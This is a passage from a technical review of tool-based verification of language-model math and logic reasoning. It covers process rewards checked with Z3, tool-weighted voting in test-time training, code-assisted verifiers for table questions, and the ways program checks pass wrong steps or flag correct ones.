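$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}.$$

The parsing and format terms reward output that the software can read. The consistency term checks that the steps and the final solution can all be true at once, and the last term penalizes contradictions. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a perfect attempt earns 1.55, while a wrong answer with otherwise flawless steps earns 0.60. If the model's version of the clues has no solution, the attempt earns only $r_{\text{base}}$.

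Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 puzzles from ZebraLogic and tested them on 700 others. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved completely. For the untrained models and those trained with a reward based only on the answer, it shows the better result from two prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
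| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

The 49.7-point gain in the abstract compares the trained 4B model with its untrained version. Training with a reward for the answer alone gives 43 of those points. SPRING beats the answer-only reward by 6 to 15 points for every model, with similar leads on law school admission problems and on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

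Without the novelty term, SPRING did worse than the answer-only reward for three of the four models, even though Z3 still checked for contradictions. For the 4B model, also removing the contradiction penalty raised the score from 61.4 to 66.1, the same as the answer-only reward with the same prompt. Penalizing bad steps helped little unless the model was also rewarded for progress. Solved puzzles took 22 steps with the full reward and 35 without the novelty term.

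Z3 checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues. A model that misreads a clue can reason correctly from the misreading and still receive half of the reward for its steps. Of the 184 puzzles that the 4B model got wrong, Ali and colleagues classify 84 as consistent with the solver. On the largest puzzles, 64% of attempts were satisfiable in Z3 but only 20% were correct. The accuracy term in the reward limits this problem during training, but it requires an answer key.

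### Checked answers as votes

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test problems without an answer key. The model samples many solutions to each problem, and training rewards the ones that reach the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model more likely to give it.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a tool check to the vote. In their method, T³RL, a small verifier model turns each solution into a Python program, and the interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as verified and gets extra weight. The stand-in for the correct answer becomes

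$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\omega & \text{if solution } i \text{ is verified,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the answer of solution $i$. The best results came with $\omega = 5$. Suppose that 30 of 64 solutions give a wrong answer and 20 give the right one, with the rest scattered. A plain vote picks the wrong answer. If 2 of the 30 and 12 of the 20 pass the check, the weighted totals are 28 + 10 = 38 and 8 + 60 = 68, and the right answer wins.

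The check covers the answer, not the steps. A solution with two errors that cancel can pass, and a program that repeats a solution's misreading of the problem will usually print the same wrong answer.

T³RL beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, across five small models and three sets of problems. The largest relative gain was 31.6%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or an average of 1.5 more problems out of 30. On MATH500 the same model went from 73.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

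Part of the gain came from having a verifier at all. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3% without running code and to 20.8% when it ran code. A 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 20.0% without running code and 21.7% with it, so running code helped the larger verifier less.

The small verifier's judgments were right only about 73% of the time, so Liao and colleagues give verified solutions more votes and don't discard the rest. When they tried discarding, the results were less reliable because the verifier's mistakes removed correct solutions. GenPRM's consensus filter can be stricter because losing half of a large pool of solutions does little harm, while a test problem may have only a few correct solutions.

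The stage at which the tool was used also mattered. When Liao and colleagues let the model call Python while solving and then took a plain vote, accuracy fell below that of plain voting without tools. They suggest that errors in tool calls mixed with errors in reasoning, and that voting reinforced both.

In a test on truth-teller puzzles with two characters, the verifier wrote Z3 constraints instead of Python code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% before this training, 48.6% after training with plain voting and 78.5% after training with T³RL. These puzzles suit the method unusually well because two or three constraints capture the whole problem and the main risk is a translation error.

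The trained model needs no tool when it answers. It uses about 1,630 tokens per problem, while sampling 16 solutions from the untrained model and taking the same weighted vote uses 96,000. Both methods score 20.8% on AIME 2024, and on MATH500 the trained model scores 74.6%, compared with 65.5% for the weighted vote. However, the trained model had already seen these problems in training, though without their answers. When Liao and colleagues trained it on MATH500 and tested it on AIME 2024, it scored 14.7%, compared with 10.8% for plain voting.

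## Which errors a program can and cannot catch

A tool check can expose a wrong step only if some program gives a result that conflicts with it. Such a program is easy to write for an arithmetic error like 17 × 24 = 398, but much harder to write for a step that calculates correctly and answers a different question from the one in the problem.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, studied how well language models find the first wrong step in student solutions. Their prompts include two examples that show the difference. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and sells half as many clips in May. One student writes that she sold 48/2 = 16 clips in May, and another that she sold 48 × 2 = 96. The right number is 24. A verifier that copies each calculation into Python would run:

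```python
print(48 / 2 == 16)
print(48 * 2 == 96)
```

This prints False and then True, so the program catches the arithmetic slip but misses the misreading. The verifier could have tested `48 / 2 == 96`, which is False. But it can only write that test if it has read "half as many" correctly, in which case the critique has found the error before the code runs.

### Sorting errors by whether a test exists

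The table gives one wrong step for each kind of error and what a program shows when it tests the step.

| Kind of error | Example of a wrong step | What a program shows | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 17 × 24 = 398 | The product is 408 | Yes |
| Algebraic identity | $(x-2)^2 = x^2-4$ | At $x=0$ the sides are 4 and −4 | Yes |
| Equation solving | $x^2 = 5x$, so $x = 5$ | A solver returns 0 and 5 | Yes |
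| Counting | 21 three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5 | A loop from 100 to 999 finds 15 | Yes, if the set is small enough |
| Units | 90 km/h for 20 minutes covers 1,800 km | A unit library gives 30 km | Yes |
| False universal claim | $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n \ge 0$ | At $n=40$ the value is 41 × 41 | Yes, if the search gets that far |
| Misread problem | "Half as many as 48" becomes 48 × 2 = 96 | The product is right | No |
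| Unjustified assumption | Two sides of a triangle are 5 and 12, so the third is $\sqrt{5^2+12^2}=13$ | The square root is right, but the problem gives no right angle | Rarely |
| Theorem outside its conditions | $1+2+4+\dots = \frac{1}{1-2} = -1$ | The fraction is −1, but the formula needs a ratio between −1 and 1 | Rarely |
| Gap in a proof | The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ for $n = 1$ to 4, so they do for every $n$ | Every further value of $n$ agrees | No |

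A program can check a count directly only when it can list every case. No program can list all the orders of a 52-card deck, but the verifier can test the same formula on a deck of five. A search for a counterexample can also stop too soon. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39 but not for 40, so a program that stops at 30 finds no counterexample.

A program can test whether a claim is true, but the steps in the last four rows either give no good reason for their claims or make claims that belong to another problem. The step about odd numbers is the clearest case. Its conclusion is true, so a verifier that tests the formula up to $n = 1{,}000$ will find no counterexample and may pass the step, even though the step's four examples don't prove the formula.

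"Rarely" in the table means that a good test exists, but the verifier has to check for that specific error. If it uses Z3 to test whether the two known sides force the third to be 13, the solver can return a triangle with a third side of 10. If it adds the first ten terms of the series, it gets 1,023, which is far from −1. A program that only re-evaluates the formula in the step misses both errors. A proof assistant would also reject the proof that has a gap, if the proof is translated faithfully.

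Sorting errors by subject doesn't separate those a program can catch from those it can't. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, trained a PRM that first predicts whether a step contains a math error or a consistency error and then scores the step. Their math errors include bad arithmetic, which a program can catch, but also invalid implications and misapplied formulas, which it often can't. Their consistency errors are conflicts with the question, earlier steps or a stated constraint. A program can catch some of these, for example by comparing a number with the value that an earlier step gave it. Separating the two types added little to the PRM's accuracy. On PRMBench, a benchmark of subtle step errors, it scored 67.7 with the two types and 67.3 when they were merged.

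### Verifying answers about tables

Solutions to questions about tables can contain both kinds of error. Solving these questions requires finding the right rows, which depends on reading the question, and then counting, adding or comparing them, which a program can do reliably. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) retrained GenPRM for this task and measured what the code contributed to each verdict.

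They largely kept the original training method, including the consensus filter, but sampled only eight solutions per question. The training questions came from two collections based on Wikipedia tables. WTQ contains questions to answer, and TabFact contains statements to judge as true or false. For testing, they added two datasets that GenPRM had not trained on: CRT, which has harder questions about Wikipedia tables, and SciTab, which has claims about tables in scientific papers.

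Tang and colleagues also checked the filter by hand. In 50 solutions sampled before filtering, 84.2% of the steps were correct, compared with 94.4% in 50 sampled afterward. They take this as a sign of clean data. But if the figures count correct steps, as the description suggests, the filter also removed many of the wrong steps that a verifier needs to learn from.

The main test used 300 solutions from the four collections, with every step labelled by hand. Of the 1,916 steps, 1,366 were correct and 550 wrong, so a verifier that always answered "correct" would score 71.3%. The table shows the percentage of steps that each verifier judged correctly.

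| Verifier | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-7B without code | 80.99 | 80.29 | 71.58 | 75.00 |
| GenPRM-7B with code | 91.38 | 90.13 | 77.58 | 84.93 |
| GenPRM-32B without code | 84.79 | 87.50 | 79.80 | 80.92 |
| GenPRM-32B with code | 93.71 | 94.72 | 83.22 | 85.71 |
| QwQ-32B as a judge, no code | 90.29 | 88.56 | 81.60 | 84.82 |

Using code raised the 7B model's accuracy by about ten percentage points on three collections and by six on CRT. On WTQ, its share of misjudged steps fell from 19% to under 9%. The 32B model gained less, 3.4 to 8.9 points. Without code, the 7B model did about as well on CRT as a verifier that approves every step, assuming 71.3% of CRT's steps are correct. That figure covers more than CRT, so CRT's own share may differ.

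Having learned to expect a program's output doesn't seem to be why GenPRM does badly without code. Tang and colleagues trained a second 7B model to write critiques only, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points of GenPRM's without code on every collection. Two more elaborate kinds of written critique didn't close the gap left by removing code either. One checks each step under five headings, such as its data and its arithmetic, and the other turns the step into a question and answers it.

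With code, the 7B model also matched or beat QwQ-32B, a model more than four times its size, on every collection except CRT. But running the programs made verification take about twice as long for the 7B model and two to three times as long for the 32B one.

### Where the code helped and where it hurt

Tang and colleagues then picked 60 steps at random from those on which GenPRM gave different verdicts with and without code. The version with code was right on 43 of them, and the version without code was right on the other 17. Because the sample is small, the true share of such disagreements in which the version with code is right could be from about 60% to 80%.

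The code helped with numerical work, such as counting, adding up a column or checking whether a value passes a threshold, and with looking up particular rows, columns or cells. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many teams in a racing season had at least three drivers. The solution counts each team's drivers correctly and lists five teams, but gives the answer as 4. A program that counts the list prints 5.

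Lookup also lets a program catch misquoted facts. When the facts are in a table, the program can fetch the cell and compare it with the value in the step, whereas in a word problem the verifier has to read the facts correctly from sentences.

The code hurt verification when the program printed much or all of the table for a claim about a few cells. The verifier then had to find the relevant values in a long output, which the program should have done. The code also hurt when the verifier mixed up row numbers. In the racing table, entry 3 is Petri Suvanto if the header counts as entry 0, but it is Maciej Bernacik, who drove for another team, if the program has removed the header. Neither lookup produces an error message.

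### Better verdicts, but few more right answers

Tang and colleagues also used the verifiers for Best-of-N with eight solutions per question, keeping the one with the highest average step score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last row shows how often at least one of the eight solutions was right.

| How the answer was chosen | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
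| Majority vote, no verifier | 64.86 | 88.52 | 56.45 | 62.58 |
| 7B verifier, critique only | 62.88 | 88.44 | 51.51 | 60.07 |
| 7B verifier, critique and code | 66.09 | 90.20 | 53.31 | 60.64 |
| 32B verifier, critique only | 67.48 | 91.86 | 55.08 | 63.36 |
| 32B verifier, critique and code | 68.92 | 92.42 | 56.00 | 63.78 |
| At least one right answer among the eight | 82.52 | 97.72 | 71.01 | 88.39 |

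On SciTab, code raised the 7B verifier's step accuracy by ten points but its share of right answers by only 0.6 points. On WTQ, a ten-point gain in step accuracy came with a 3.2-point gain in right answers. The 7B verifier with code beat a majority vote by 1.2 and 1.7 points on the two datasets it had trained on, and lost to it on the other two. The last row overstates the room for improvement on TabFact and SciTab, where there are only two or three possible answers and at least one of eight solutions will often be right by luck.

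Tang and colleagues sorted solutions by their average step score and found that a higher score did not reliably indicate a correct answer. Their explanation is that steps in a table question depend on each other only loosely, while the average weights every step equally. In the racing solution, seven of the eight steps are correct, so even a perfect verifier would give it an average of about 0.88 despite its wrong answer.

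The opposite happens in a question about which of two election polls gave a candidate the larger lead. The solution takes its numbers from the wrong polls but still names the right poll. Human annotators marked four of its five steps as wrong, so a perfect verifier would score it 0.2. Its subtractions, 40.6 − 19.6 = 21.0 and 35.6 − 17.2 = 18.4, are correct, so a program that tested only those would have passed them. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, would fix the racing case but make the poll case worse.

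A hand check of 100 solutions from each collection supports this explanation. If errors carry forward, no correct step should follow a wrong one. This held for 86 of the solutions from WTQ and 81 from TabFact, but only 63 from CRT and 50 from SciTab.

When the 32B verifier chose answers about tables, giving more weight to its verdicts on the last steps raised its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on WTQ, 1.1 on TabFact, 4.6 on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab. On all four datasets, this gain was larger than the gain from code, although code improved the verdicts themselves.

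### How common each kind of error is

A tool's value also depends on how often solutions contain errors that it can test for. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *OMNI-MATH*. They gave GPT-4o an Olympiad-level problem, its standard answer and a model's solution cut into steps, and asked it to judge each step and explain any error. They concluded that models of the time often made logical missteps. However, the diagnoses came from a single model. In their check, GPT-4o agreed with people in 98% of cases on whether a final answer matched the standard one, but explaining why a step is wrong is harder.

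Some later collections rely on human labels. Srivatsa and colleagues used 1,002 student solutions to grade-school word problems, each labeled with one of seven error types. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students labeled solutions to 204 competition problems by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems that had a final answer, but their reasoning was sound in only 39.7%.

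*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond mathematics, with 3,595 solutions by fifteen models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Annotators marked the first wrong step and its type. A computational error is a miscalculation. A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from the available information, and a knowledge error relies on a false outside fact. A factual error contradicts the problem, for example by saying that John lives in London when the problem says he lives in New York.

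The table compares the three collections. The LSR-Ben figures for all sciences and all logic problems combine the rates Sun and colleagues report for each field.

| Solutions | Errors in calculation or units | Most common other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student solutions to word problems (Srivatsa and colleagues) | 18% | Misunderstood question 29%, missing or extra quantity 24% |
| Flawed solutions to competition problems (Guo and colleagues) | At most 6% | Logical fallacy 60%, guessing 34% |
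| LSR-Ben, four sciences | 18% | Logical 34%, knowledge 26% |
| LSR-Ben, chemistry only | 47% | Logical 29%, knowledge 13% |
| LSR-Ben, five kinds of logic | 1% | Logical 89% |

Calculation errors are a minority in every subject, though in chemistry they are nearly half. Sun and colleagues report 9% for the whole benchmark, but this figure is not very informative on its own because more than half of the flawed solutions come from logic problems that involve almost no calculation.

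The share of testable errors is probably higher than the second column shows, because a program can test some "logical" errors. The deductive problems in LSR-Ben come from FOLIO, a set of puzzles solvable by first-order logic alone. A solver or prover could test many of those steps if the verifier translated them correctly. On competition problems, the label covers errors that are harder to test. Guessing is mostly the gap in a proof from the first table, where a solution generalizes from a few cases to all of them. If the guess is right, running a program on more cases won't reveal the gap.

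Sun and colleagues also measured how often models miss each type of error. They asked four strong general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the first wrong step without tools or extended reasoning. On average, the models missed 36% of the computational errors, which are the type a program handles best, compared with 29% of the knowledge errors, 25% of the logical errors and 22% of the factual errors.

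Miss rates varied widely around the average. GPT-5.5 missed 43% of the computational errors and 17% of the logical ones, while DeepSeek-v3.2 missed 19% and 28%. The benchmark also had only about 150 computational errors. Extended reasoning raised every model's overall score, so it may well have helped them catch some of the computational errors without any tool.

These rates put a rough upper limit on what a calculator could add. A program that caught every computational error the four models missed would catch an additional 3% or so of the flawed solutions in the whole benchmark (36% of 9%). In chemistry, assuming the same miss rate, it would catch about 17%.

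### Misread questions surface late

Misreadings are the largest group of errors in the student solutions, and models also tend to place them in the wrong step. Srivatsa and colleagues measured the distance between the step each of six models picked and the true first error, as a fraction of the solution's length. The models showed no bias toward earlier or later steps for calculation and unit errors. They picked a step well after the real one for misunderstood questions, and one slightly too early for missing or extra quantities.

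A likely reason is that a misreading doesn't conflict with the steps around it. After the student writes 48 × 2 = 96, the next step correctly adds 48 and 96 to get 144. Only a comparison with the problem reveals the error, and a reader working forward through the steps may not go back to the problem until the final answer looks odd. Running code on each step does not help, because every calculation after the misreading comes out True. ProcessBench gives credit only for identifying the first wrong step, so a verifier that flags the error at the end scores the same as one that misses it.

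Even with the reference solution, the best of the 2024 models in the study located only 64.1% of the first errors, compared with 54.9% when it saw just the problem and the student's work. Most of the models improved further when they first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, which made it easier to see where the student's work diverged from it.

### Why ParaStepVerifier leaves calculation errors out

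Guo and colleagues designed ParaStepVerifier to catch errors that programs miss. It sends each step of a solution to a language model in a separate request, together with the problem and the other steps. The prompt lists the kinds of error to look for: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. The paper's annotators also labeled calculation errors, but the prompt omits these because, Guo and colleagues explain, function calls to an outside tool can often deal with them.

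The lack of a specific check for calculation errors matters little on the ParaStepVerifier data, where logical fallacies and guessing account for 93.9% of the flawed solutions. Calculation errors, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities together make up the other 6.1%. But ParaStepVerifier makes no function calls, and a developer who uses it alone has nothing that looks specifically for a wrong product in the middle of a proof. In chemistry, that would leave out calculation errors, the most common type. The design makes more sense alongside a program that checks the calculations, as in the system of Zi and colleagues.

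Listing the error types in the prompt did improve the models' verdicts. Guo and colleagues measured F1 for labelling whole solutions as flawed or sound, which differs from the ProcessBench F1. Qwen3-32B scored 62.8 when asked only to judge the solution, 77.1 when the prompt listed the error types, and 82.6 when it also judged one step at a time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list raised the score from 75.9 to 82.8, and judging one step at a time added only 0.6.

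Most of the solutions are flawed, so a verifier that rejected every one would reach an F1 of about 75 on the 146 problems with a final answer. The full method exceeded that with Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not with QwQ-32B (74.3) or o1-mini (71.4).

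## How a tool check gives the wrong verdict

A verifier may write a program that misses an error a different program could catch. A check can accept a wrong step (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Both can happen even when the code runs without crashing and the interpreter calculates correctly.

### Testing the wrong claim

Suppose a problem asks for the real roots of $\sqrt{x+6} = x$. A solution squares both sides, rearranges the result to $x^2-x-6=0$, and concludes that $x = 3$ or $x = -2$. But $-2$ does not satisfy the original equation, because $\sqrt{4}$ is 2. Squaring introduced this extraneous root because 2 and $-2$ have the same square.

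A verifier might take the quadratic from the step and solve it:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve

x = symbols('x')
print(solve(x**2 - x - 6, x))
```

This prints `[-2, 3]`, which matches the step, so the verifier passes it. It could instead put both values into the original equation:

```python
from sympy import sqrt

for r in (3, -2):
    print(r, sqrt(r + 6) == r)
```

This prints:

```text
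3 True
-2 False
```

Solving the quadratic tests only the algebra after the squaring. Substituting into the original equation tests what the problem asked.

An entailment test with Z3 would pass the step too. If $\sqrt{x+6}=x$, then $x=3$, so the statement "$x=3$ or $x=-2$" is true and Z3 finds no counterexample. The mistake is presenting both values as solutions, and the verifier can catch it only by checking the converse, that each value satisfies the equation.

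Substitution can't reveal a missing solution, such as the 0 lost by dividing $x^2=5x$ by $x$. Solving the original equation with SymPy covers both cases, because `solve` returns only 3 for the equation with the square root and both 0 and 5 for $x^2=5x$.

The verifier also has to interpret the step correctly. A solution may list 3 and −2 as candidates and discard −2 in the next step. GenPRM receives only the steps so far, so if it rejects the list because −2 fails the substitution, it wrongly flags a correct solution.

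### Checks that test nothing

A program can also print True regardless of whether the step is right. Here is such a check for the coat problem, where the correct total is 220.32:

```python
total = 221.32
claimed = 221.32
print(abs(total - claimed) < 0.005)
```

The verifier has copied the step's result twice and compared it with itself. This mistake is easier to miss in a thirty-line script than in a three-line one.

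*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints enough of its verifier's scripts to show how a tool check can give the wrong verdict. The team sampled 50 solutions to each problem in TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems that goes up to research level. A model split each solution into steps, wrote a SymPy script for each calculation, compared the output with the step, and marked the whole solution 0 or 1.

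On the two hardest levels, the verifier found an average of 8.2 steps per solution and ran a script for 83% of them. It marked 88% of the steps correct. Gao and colleagues say they compared its verdicts with manual grading, but they report no precision or recall, so its error rate is unknown.

Gao and colleagues' use of a tie-breaker gives indirect evidence that their verifier passes wrong solutions. Before verification, they grouped solutions that gave the same answer and kept one from each group, so at most one of the remaining solutions to a problem could be right. In 31% of the problems, several of these solutions still tied for the top score. Gao and colleagues interpret this as several solutions receiving perfect marks, which would mean the verifier passed at least one wrong solution in each of those problems.

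The first worked case is a cosmology problem whose solution gets two integrals wrong. Both have the wrong power of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a bell curve, and one has a factor of $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. The scripts recomputed both integrals from their definitions and found both errors, and the solution correctly received a score of 0.

The verifier passed the other six steps. In three of them, it took the wrong integrals as given and confirmed only that the solution had combined them correctly. This does no harm if the aim is to find the first wrong step and the verifier has already found it. But if it had skipped the two integrals, it would have found no errors in a wrong solution.

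One of the three checks doesn't test even the algebra. The step simplifies the final formula with the identity $\operatorname{erfc}(-y) = 1+\operatorname{erf}(y)$, where erf and erfc are functions that measure areas under a bell curve. The printed step has $1+\operatorname{erfc}(y)$, which is wrong. The script prints a typed-in copy of the final formula, with the correct erf, and compares it with nothing. The verifier marked the step correct. The erfc may be a misprint in the paper, but the script would have printed the same formula whatever the step contained.

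The second case is a harder problem about particles created in the early universe. Gao and colleagues note that the verifier's script for one step contained only comments stating the result, so it calculated nothing. This is one reason to treat the 83% as a count of scripts rather than real tests.

Another step in that solution claims that an integral has the imaginary part $-\sqrt{k^2-m^2a^2}/H$, where the letters stand for quantities in the problem. The script doesn't integrate anything. It starts from an expression for the integral that the verifier typed in, with the imaginary part

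$$-\frac{ma}{H}\sqrt{X^2-1}, \qquad X = \frac{k}{ma}.$$

The paper gives the script's output as $-\sqrt{k^2-m^2a^2}/(Ha)$, and the verifier rejected the step for lacking the extra $a$. But substituting $X$ by hand gives the solution's value, without the extra $a$. Either the paper misprints the script, or the output did not come from that script. Gao and colleagues say the solution was far from the expert answer, so the verdict was correct, but the verifier's evidence does not support it.

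### Conditions lost in translation

A program can test the right equation and still give the wrong verdict if it allows values that the claim excludes. Suppose a step is the claim that $4x+6y=15$ has a solution in integers. The claim is false, because the left side is even for all integers $x$ and $y$. If the verifier declares $x$ and $y$ as real numbers, Z3 finds a solution such as $x=0$, $y=2.5$, and the step passes. If it declares them as integers, Z3 finds no solution, and the step fails.

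Dropping the same condition can also produce a false alarm. The claim $n^2 \ge n$ holds for every whole number but fails at $n = 0.5$, so a solver that treats $n$ as real returns a counterexample that the problem doesn't allow. A step that solves $x^3=8$ over the real numbers correctly gives $x=2$, but SymPy solves over the complex numbers by default and returns three roots, so a verifier that compares the lists may report that the solution missed two.

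Sometimes a solution drops a condition and the verifier doesn't check for it. In the cosmology problem, a density proportional to $1+bX$ counts only where it is positive. The solution rewrites $1+bX>0$ as $X>-1/b$, which is right only for positive $b$. With $b=-1$, the condition is $X<1$, but the solution's version gives $X>1$. The problem calls $b$ a constant without giving its sign. Although $b$ may well be meant to be positive, none of the eight scripts checks this step.

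### Tolerances that hide or invent errors

The half-cent tolerance from the coat example suits prices, but it would also accept a probability of 0.0021 where the correct value is 0.0012, an error of 75%.

Rounding can make a verifier reject a correct step. Python usually stores decimals to about 16 significant digits, so `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` prints 0.0 although the exact answer is 1. A step that correctly gives 1 then fails the check, and no reasonable tolerance helps, because the rounding error is as large as the answer. Python stores whole numbers exactly, so `(10**16 + 1) - 10**16` prints 1.

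Avoiding decimals altogether can also lead to wrong verdicts. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a method that accepts two answers as equal only if it can formally prove that they are. On 300 examples it never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected four correct ones. In one of these, the answer was 0.4667 and the reference was 7/15. The two numbers differ by about 7 parts in 100,000, so the relative tolerance that Zi and colleagues use for physics would also reject the answer. Whether it should count as correct depends on whether the problem required an exact value.

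### When the library cannot decide

Another of the four rejections occurred because the method could not prove that $x^2/3+y^2/4-1=0$ and $x^2/3+y^2/4=1$ are the same equation, although the second only moves the 1 to the other side. The method counted this undecided case as a difference.

In an example from *T1* (2025), the tool check, ToolV, rejected a correct solution that a critic working in words had accepted. The code used SymPy to simplify both expressions before comparing them with `==`, but simplifying does not guarantee that equal expressions end up in the same form. For example, SymPy leaves both $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ as they are, so the comparison returns False.

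The paper recommends SymPy's `Eq` instead. But `Eq` often returns the equation unevaluated when it can't immediately determine that the two sides are equal, which gives the verifier no verdict. Simplifying the difference between the two sides is still the safer test.

Some evaluations send undecided cases to a language model. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) accepts an answer if SymPy simplifies its difference from the reference to zero, and sends every other answer to three general models to judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared one such judge, OpenAI's o3, with math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules. They collected 168 answers on which the two disagreed, and o3 was right on 94% of them according to human labels. The sample contains only disagreements,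 so it doesn't measure how often both were wrong. The answers were matrices, piecewise functions and other complicated objects, on which fixed rules are especially unreliable. For plain numbers the gap is probably much smaller.

A library has to parse two formulas before it can compare them. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checking program that dropped the exponent when parsing $a^2$ and another that sometimes stalled. *TinyV* (2025) classifies the correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, and its examples include pairs of answers that differ only in a space or in whether infinity has a plus sign. These programs compare final answers, but a step verifier that extracts formulas from text has the same problem.

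In advanced subjects, the library may have no suitable function. Gao and colleagues report that their verifier can check polynomial algebra, standard derivatives and integrals, and residues (used to evaluate integrals with complex numbers). It can check approximations and limits only partly, and it can't reliably check the tensor calculations of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. They found that the verifier sometimes flagged correct steps on such topics as unverifiable and marked the solution down for them. It could avoid these false alarms by treating an unverifiable step as undecided.

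*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks a model's claims with SymPy while the model is still writing. Each check ends as "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" interrupts the model. "Holds" means that the two sides agreed numerically, at a few sample values if the formula contains variables, and the paper states that this is not a proof. The design avoids many false alarms but lets errors through wherever SymPy can't evaluate a claim. In those cases, a step verifier would do better to rely on the critique.

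### When the output and the critique disagree

*T1* also has an example in which the tool was right. A solution gave 37 × 2 as 374, the critic working in words accepted it, and a program caught the error. In the disagreements about tables that Tang and colleagues sampled, the program was usually the better guide, so following it is a sensible default, though it can still be wrong, as in *T1*'s other example.

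Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what models do when a tool returns a wrong number. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The models had a Python interpreter and instructions to use it. The interpreter ran their code correctly, but the software changed every number in the output before the models saw it.

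The change multiplied or divided the number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and for half of the problems it also reversed the sign. With a factor of 1.1, a result of 400 would become 440 or about 363.6, with or without a minus sign. The factor stayed the same within each problem, so rerunning the code gave the same wrong result.

On average, the models gave a corrupted number as their final answer 35.5% of the time, although their average accuracy on these problems without a tool was 85.3%. Even when a model had solved a problem without the interpreter in at least two of three attempts, it gave the corrupted number 33.5% of the time. The rates ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano.

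The models were less likely to adopt errors that were easy to see. They adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The adoption rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are hard to estimate by hand. A program that crashes is therefore less likely to mislead a verifier than one with a bug that produces a plausible number.

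Yang and colleagues also presented the same wrong numbers to six of the models as a statement from the user. The models adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the interpreter. The comparison isn't exact, because the user version had no interpreter and no instruction to use one. Still, the models were evidently able to reject most of the wrong numbers.

Some models gave the wrong number even though their reasoning mentioned the conflict. Yang and colleagues had the full reasoning of two Qwen models. Among the runs that ended with a corrupted number, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger one. Some of these remarks concerned only rounding or formatting, but the reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs, respectively. The final answer warned the user in none of the smaller model's runs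 and 6.9% of the larger one's.

The same thing could happen to a step verifier that writes a sound critique, receives a wrong output and then answers No to a correct step. However, Yang and colleagues tested solvers, and a verifier, unlike a solver, already has the step's number to compare with the output. Their software also changed only numbers, so a program that printed True or False would have returned the right word, whereas a real faulty check returns the wrong one.

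They then tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told the model to compare the output with what it knew and with any result it could derive itself. "Verify" told it to respond to a conflict with "one substantively different check" instead of just repeating the code. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting values to the user and explain its choice. The table shows averages over six models, in percent.

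| Instruction | Corrupted numbers adopted | Accuracy when the output was correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 99.8 |
| Compare | 31.2 | 100.0 |
| Verify | 30.4 | 99.9 |
| Disclose | 38.6 | 99.9 |

Compare and Verify removed about a quarter of the errors without making the models distrust correct output. Disclose had almost no effect. The results varied widely between models. Verify cut the adoption rate for GPT-5.4-nano from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Compare cut it for GPT-5.4-mini from 48.8% to 23.7%. Neither instruction helped Google's Gemma-4-31B, whose rate was only 20.4% to begin with.

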